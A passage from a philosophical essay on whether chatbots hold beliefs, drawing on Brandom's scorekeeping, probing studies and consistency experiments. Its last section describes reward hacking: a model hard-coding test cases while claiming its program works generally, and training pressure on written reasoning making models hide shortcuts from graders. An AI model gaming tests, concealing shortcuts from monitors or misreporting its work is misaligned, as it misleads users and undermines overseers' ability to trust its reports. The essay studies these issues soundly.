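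This leads Beckmann and Butlin to two further candidates, a character within a single conversation and a character wherever the same model adopts it. Ann and Ben probably both talked to the helpful assistant, which was working for a different employer in each conversation. If the character is the same speaker in both, it has told them incompatible things. A barrister also argues for a landlord in the morning and a tenant in the afternoon, but the judge knows she is speaking for a client. Unless somebody has told Ann that the assistant is there to argue for the ferry, she can fairly take it at its word.

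Congdon is more sceptical. He argues that if a single prompt can reverse a model's "beliefs", they are predictions that depend heavily on context, not psychological states. His argument is strong for the ferry example but weaker for Paris, where the model changes its answer only when it is explicitly asked to pretend or put under a good deal of pressure.

The company is the easiest candidate to hold to account, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's statements. But if S is the ferry company, step 3 is no longer about an artificial system, and step 4 doesn't follow.

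### Believing something without knowing it

The most promising choice for a defender of step 3 is to treat the conversation as the speaker. Even then, it isn't clear what kind of belief the conversation would have under step 4, because Brandom distinguishes two senses of "belief". These match the two lists that Cara kept for Ann. In one sense, people believe what they acknowledge, which is roughly what they would say if asked and are ready to use as a reason. In the other, they believe whatever their claims commit them to.

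For example, Ann says that her reading group meets in the library on the first Monday of every month and that the library closes on bank holidays. Cara knows that the first Monday in May is normally a bank holiday in England, so she records Ann as committed to the claim that the group will meet in a closed library in May. Ann would deny this if asked, and she will be surprised to find the door locked, so she believes it only in the second sense.

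If a chatbot had said the same two things, Cara would add the same entry to its page without needing to know how it works, so a machine can very easily have beliefs in the second sense. But people who ask whether a chatbot believes something usually mean the first sense. They want to know whether it has anything like Ann's expectation that the door will be open. If the conclusion of the scorekeeping argument uses only the second sense, it is true of the chatbot in the way that "Ann believes they'll meet in a closed library" is true of Ann, and she would find that a very odd description of her state of mind.

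The second sense also depends on acknowledgement, since Cara could add the entry about May only because Ann had acknowledged two other claims. A chatbot repeats its claims when asked and uses them as premises, and Brandom may count that as acknowledgement. Other philosophers want to know what produces the words.

### Inner states and what they lead to

Goldstein and Levinstein look for inner representations and dispositions to act. Their main example of a representation comes from Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that try to read a particular fact off a network's internal activity. The probes had to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and they were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers altered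 the activity to change a square, the model's next moves mostly fitted the altered board, so the model was using this information.

Othello-GPT is the reverse of Ann's case. It keeps track of the board, but it has never made a claim, and nobody holds it to any commitment. It has half of what belief requires on Goldstein and Levinstein's approach, but almost none of what belief requires on Brandom's.

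Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but they find the evidence for dispositions to act suggestive but not decisive. They add that questions about representation mainly concern the model, while questions about action mainly concern the chatbot built on it. So even on their approach, it is unclear whether any one thing has both the representations and the dispositions to act.

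Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide better evidence about action. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 separate answers. Some were estimates, such as the probability that a patient had the disease, and others were decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at given odds.

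If a model acts on a belief, a single number z between 0 and 1 should explain all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder assumed that the chance of a "yes" to decision j depends on z like this:

logit P(yes to j | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0,

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). The constants α_j and β_j allow for some decisions needing more confidence than others, but a stronger belief must always make "yes" more likely. They inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. One stated probability was nearly as informative as all the other answers together.

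Weaker models were less consistent. A bet that pays two to one should be worth taking whenever the chance of winning is above a third. The same threshold applies to deciding whether to act when missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Smaller models often used a higher threshold when the choice was presented as a bet, while the strongest models showed hardly any difference.

Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all this and still deny that models have beliefs. But the results count against the idea that a model's statements are unrelated to its decisions. A further test of two models bears on Ann and Ben's problem. The researchers generated several runs of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each run. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which run the model was continuing. So two conversations can begin with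 the same prompt, involve no role play, and still end in different beliefs. One run also helped to predict another, though less well, which suggests that the belief comes partly from the network and partly from the conversation.

A sceptic might still cite the inconsistencies. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy. A system with some mental capacity should succeed at every task for which that capacity is enough, the argument goes, so each failure makes it less likely that the system has the capacity. They answer that a failure often has a better explanation. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters, so the mistake comes more from how they take in the word than from an inability to count. People also make systematic mistakes about probability, but they can still be reasoning about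 it.

Grzankowski and colleagues themselves think people may attribute beliefs to chatbots until they find a good reason to stop. This gives Upton's residents some support, but not the kind Brandom's theory needs. For Grzankowski and colleagues, the fact that people naturally treat a chatbot as a believer is evidence that it may be one, and further evidence can outweigh it. On Brandom's theory, the treatment is part of what makes the chatbot a believer, so further evidence can't outweigh it.

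### Looking inside during a conversation

If inner states matter, a scorekeeper might hope to settle the dispute about the ferry by examining the network. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, a paper that Shanahan also worked on, give a reason to doubt that this would work. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and recorded its internal activity as it processed each possible answer. They then trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones. For a set of questions, they measured

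margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)],

where φ is the probe's score for how factual an answer looks inside the model. A positive margin means that the model marks the true answers as more factual overall, and a negative one means the opposite.

At first the margin became negative when they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe might have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give. So they added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data and retrained it to follow the facts, whatever the model was supposed to say.

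They then had the model process the text of earlier conversations. In one, a chatbot gradually came to describe itself as conscious, and in another it ended up claiming to be a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but turned negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). This happened even though Gemma hadn't written the chatbot's lines. When the text was an argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the margin went back and forth as they took turns. A story clearly labelled as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

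If a probe like this showed the model marking "the ferry pollutes less" as false while defending it to Ann, Cara would have evidence that the assistant was saying something it didn't believe, in the first sense of "believe". But she might find that the marking changes with the employer, and that the model marks the claim as true in Ann's conversation and false in Ben's. She would then have learned only that the belief goes with the conversation or the character, and would not have found an opinion about ferries that belonged to the network.

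She should also be careful about what the probe detects. The first version was unreliable on opposite day, and the second may fail in a way nobody has tested. Even a perfect probe wouldn't show what the assistant is committed to. A man who makes a promise with his fingers crossed has still made it. If a scan showed that he never meant to keep it, she would have reason to trust him less, but the promise should stay on his page.

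### Shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning

What people do can also reveal what they believe. If a man says that the ice is safe but takes the long way round the lake, most of us would judge his belief by his route. Language models now provide similar cases. A developer might ask a model for a program that sorts lists, then test it on five lists. The model can earn full marks by writing a program that recognizes those five lists and prints the right answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning first, and the shortcut often appears there.

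Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Over the run, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

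Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. In a similar run where Google hid the reasoning from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on its reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those signs, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

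Suppose such a model writes the program for five lists, leaves the shortcut out of its reasoning, and tells the user, "This program sorts any list." This statement commits the model to the program working on every list. But the program makes sense only as a way to pass a test on those five. A scorekeeper who judges by conduct will say the model believes the grader will use those lists, and perhaps that it believes the program would fail on others.

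Brandom can accept both entries. On his account, people who act intentionally acknowledge a practical commitment, so actions belong on the score along with words. The user should hold the model to its claim about the program, because it told her so, and withdraw its entitlement to that claim once she has tried a sixth list. To predict what the model will do next time, she should go by the program. When the claim and the program don't match, "What does it believe?" has no single answer unless she says whether she is asking what she can hold the model to or what it will do.

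Scoring actions therefore reduces the worry that a model can say things without meaning them, but doesn't remove it. A beginner who thought the whole job was to pass the test might write the same program and sincerely report that it worked. Google's figures also don't settle why the model didn't mention the shortcut. It may have kept track of the shortcut and left it out, or the training may have made certain words rarer without affecting anything else, in which case nothing in the model corresponds to hiding.

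Researchers could try to separate these by telling the model that the grader will use new lists. If it then writes a program that really sorts, it was probably relying on the old lists, whatever it wrote in its reasoning. They could also train a probe on the cases where the model mentions a shortcut and test it on the cases where the model doesn't, though Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that a probe trained in one setting can mislead in another.

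The ferry problem recurs here. In one conversation, the user can get an admission that the program doesn't sort, and a replacement that does. But the training changed the network, so the next conversation will start with the same habit and no commitments on the score.
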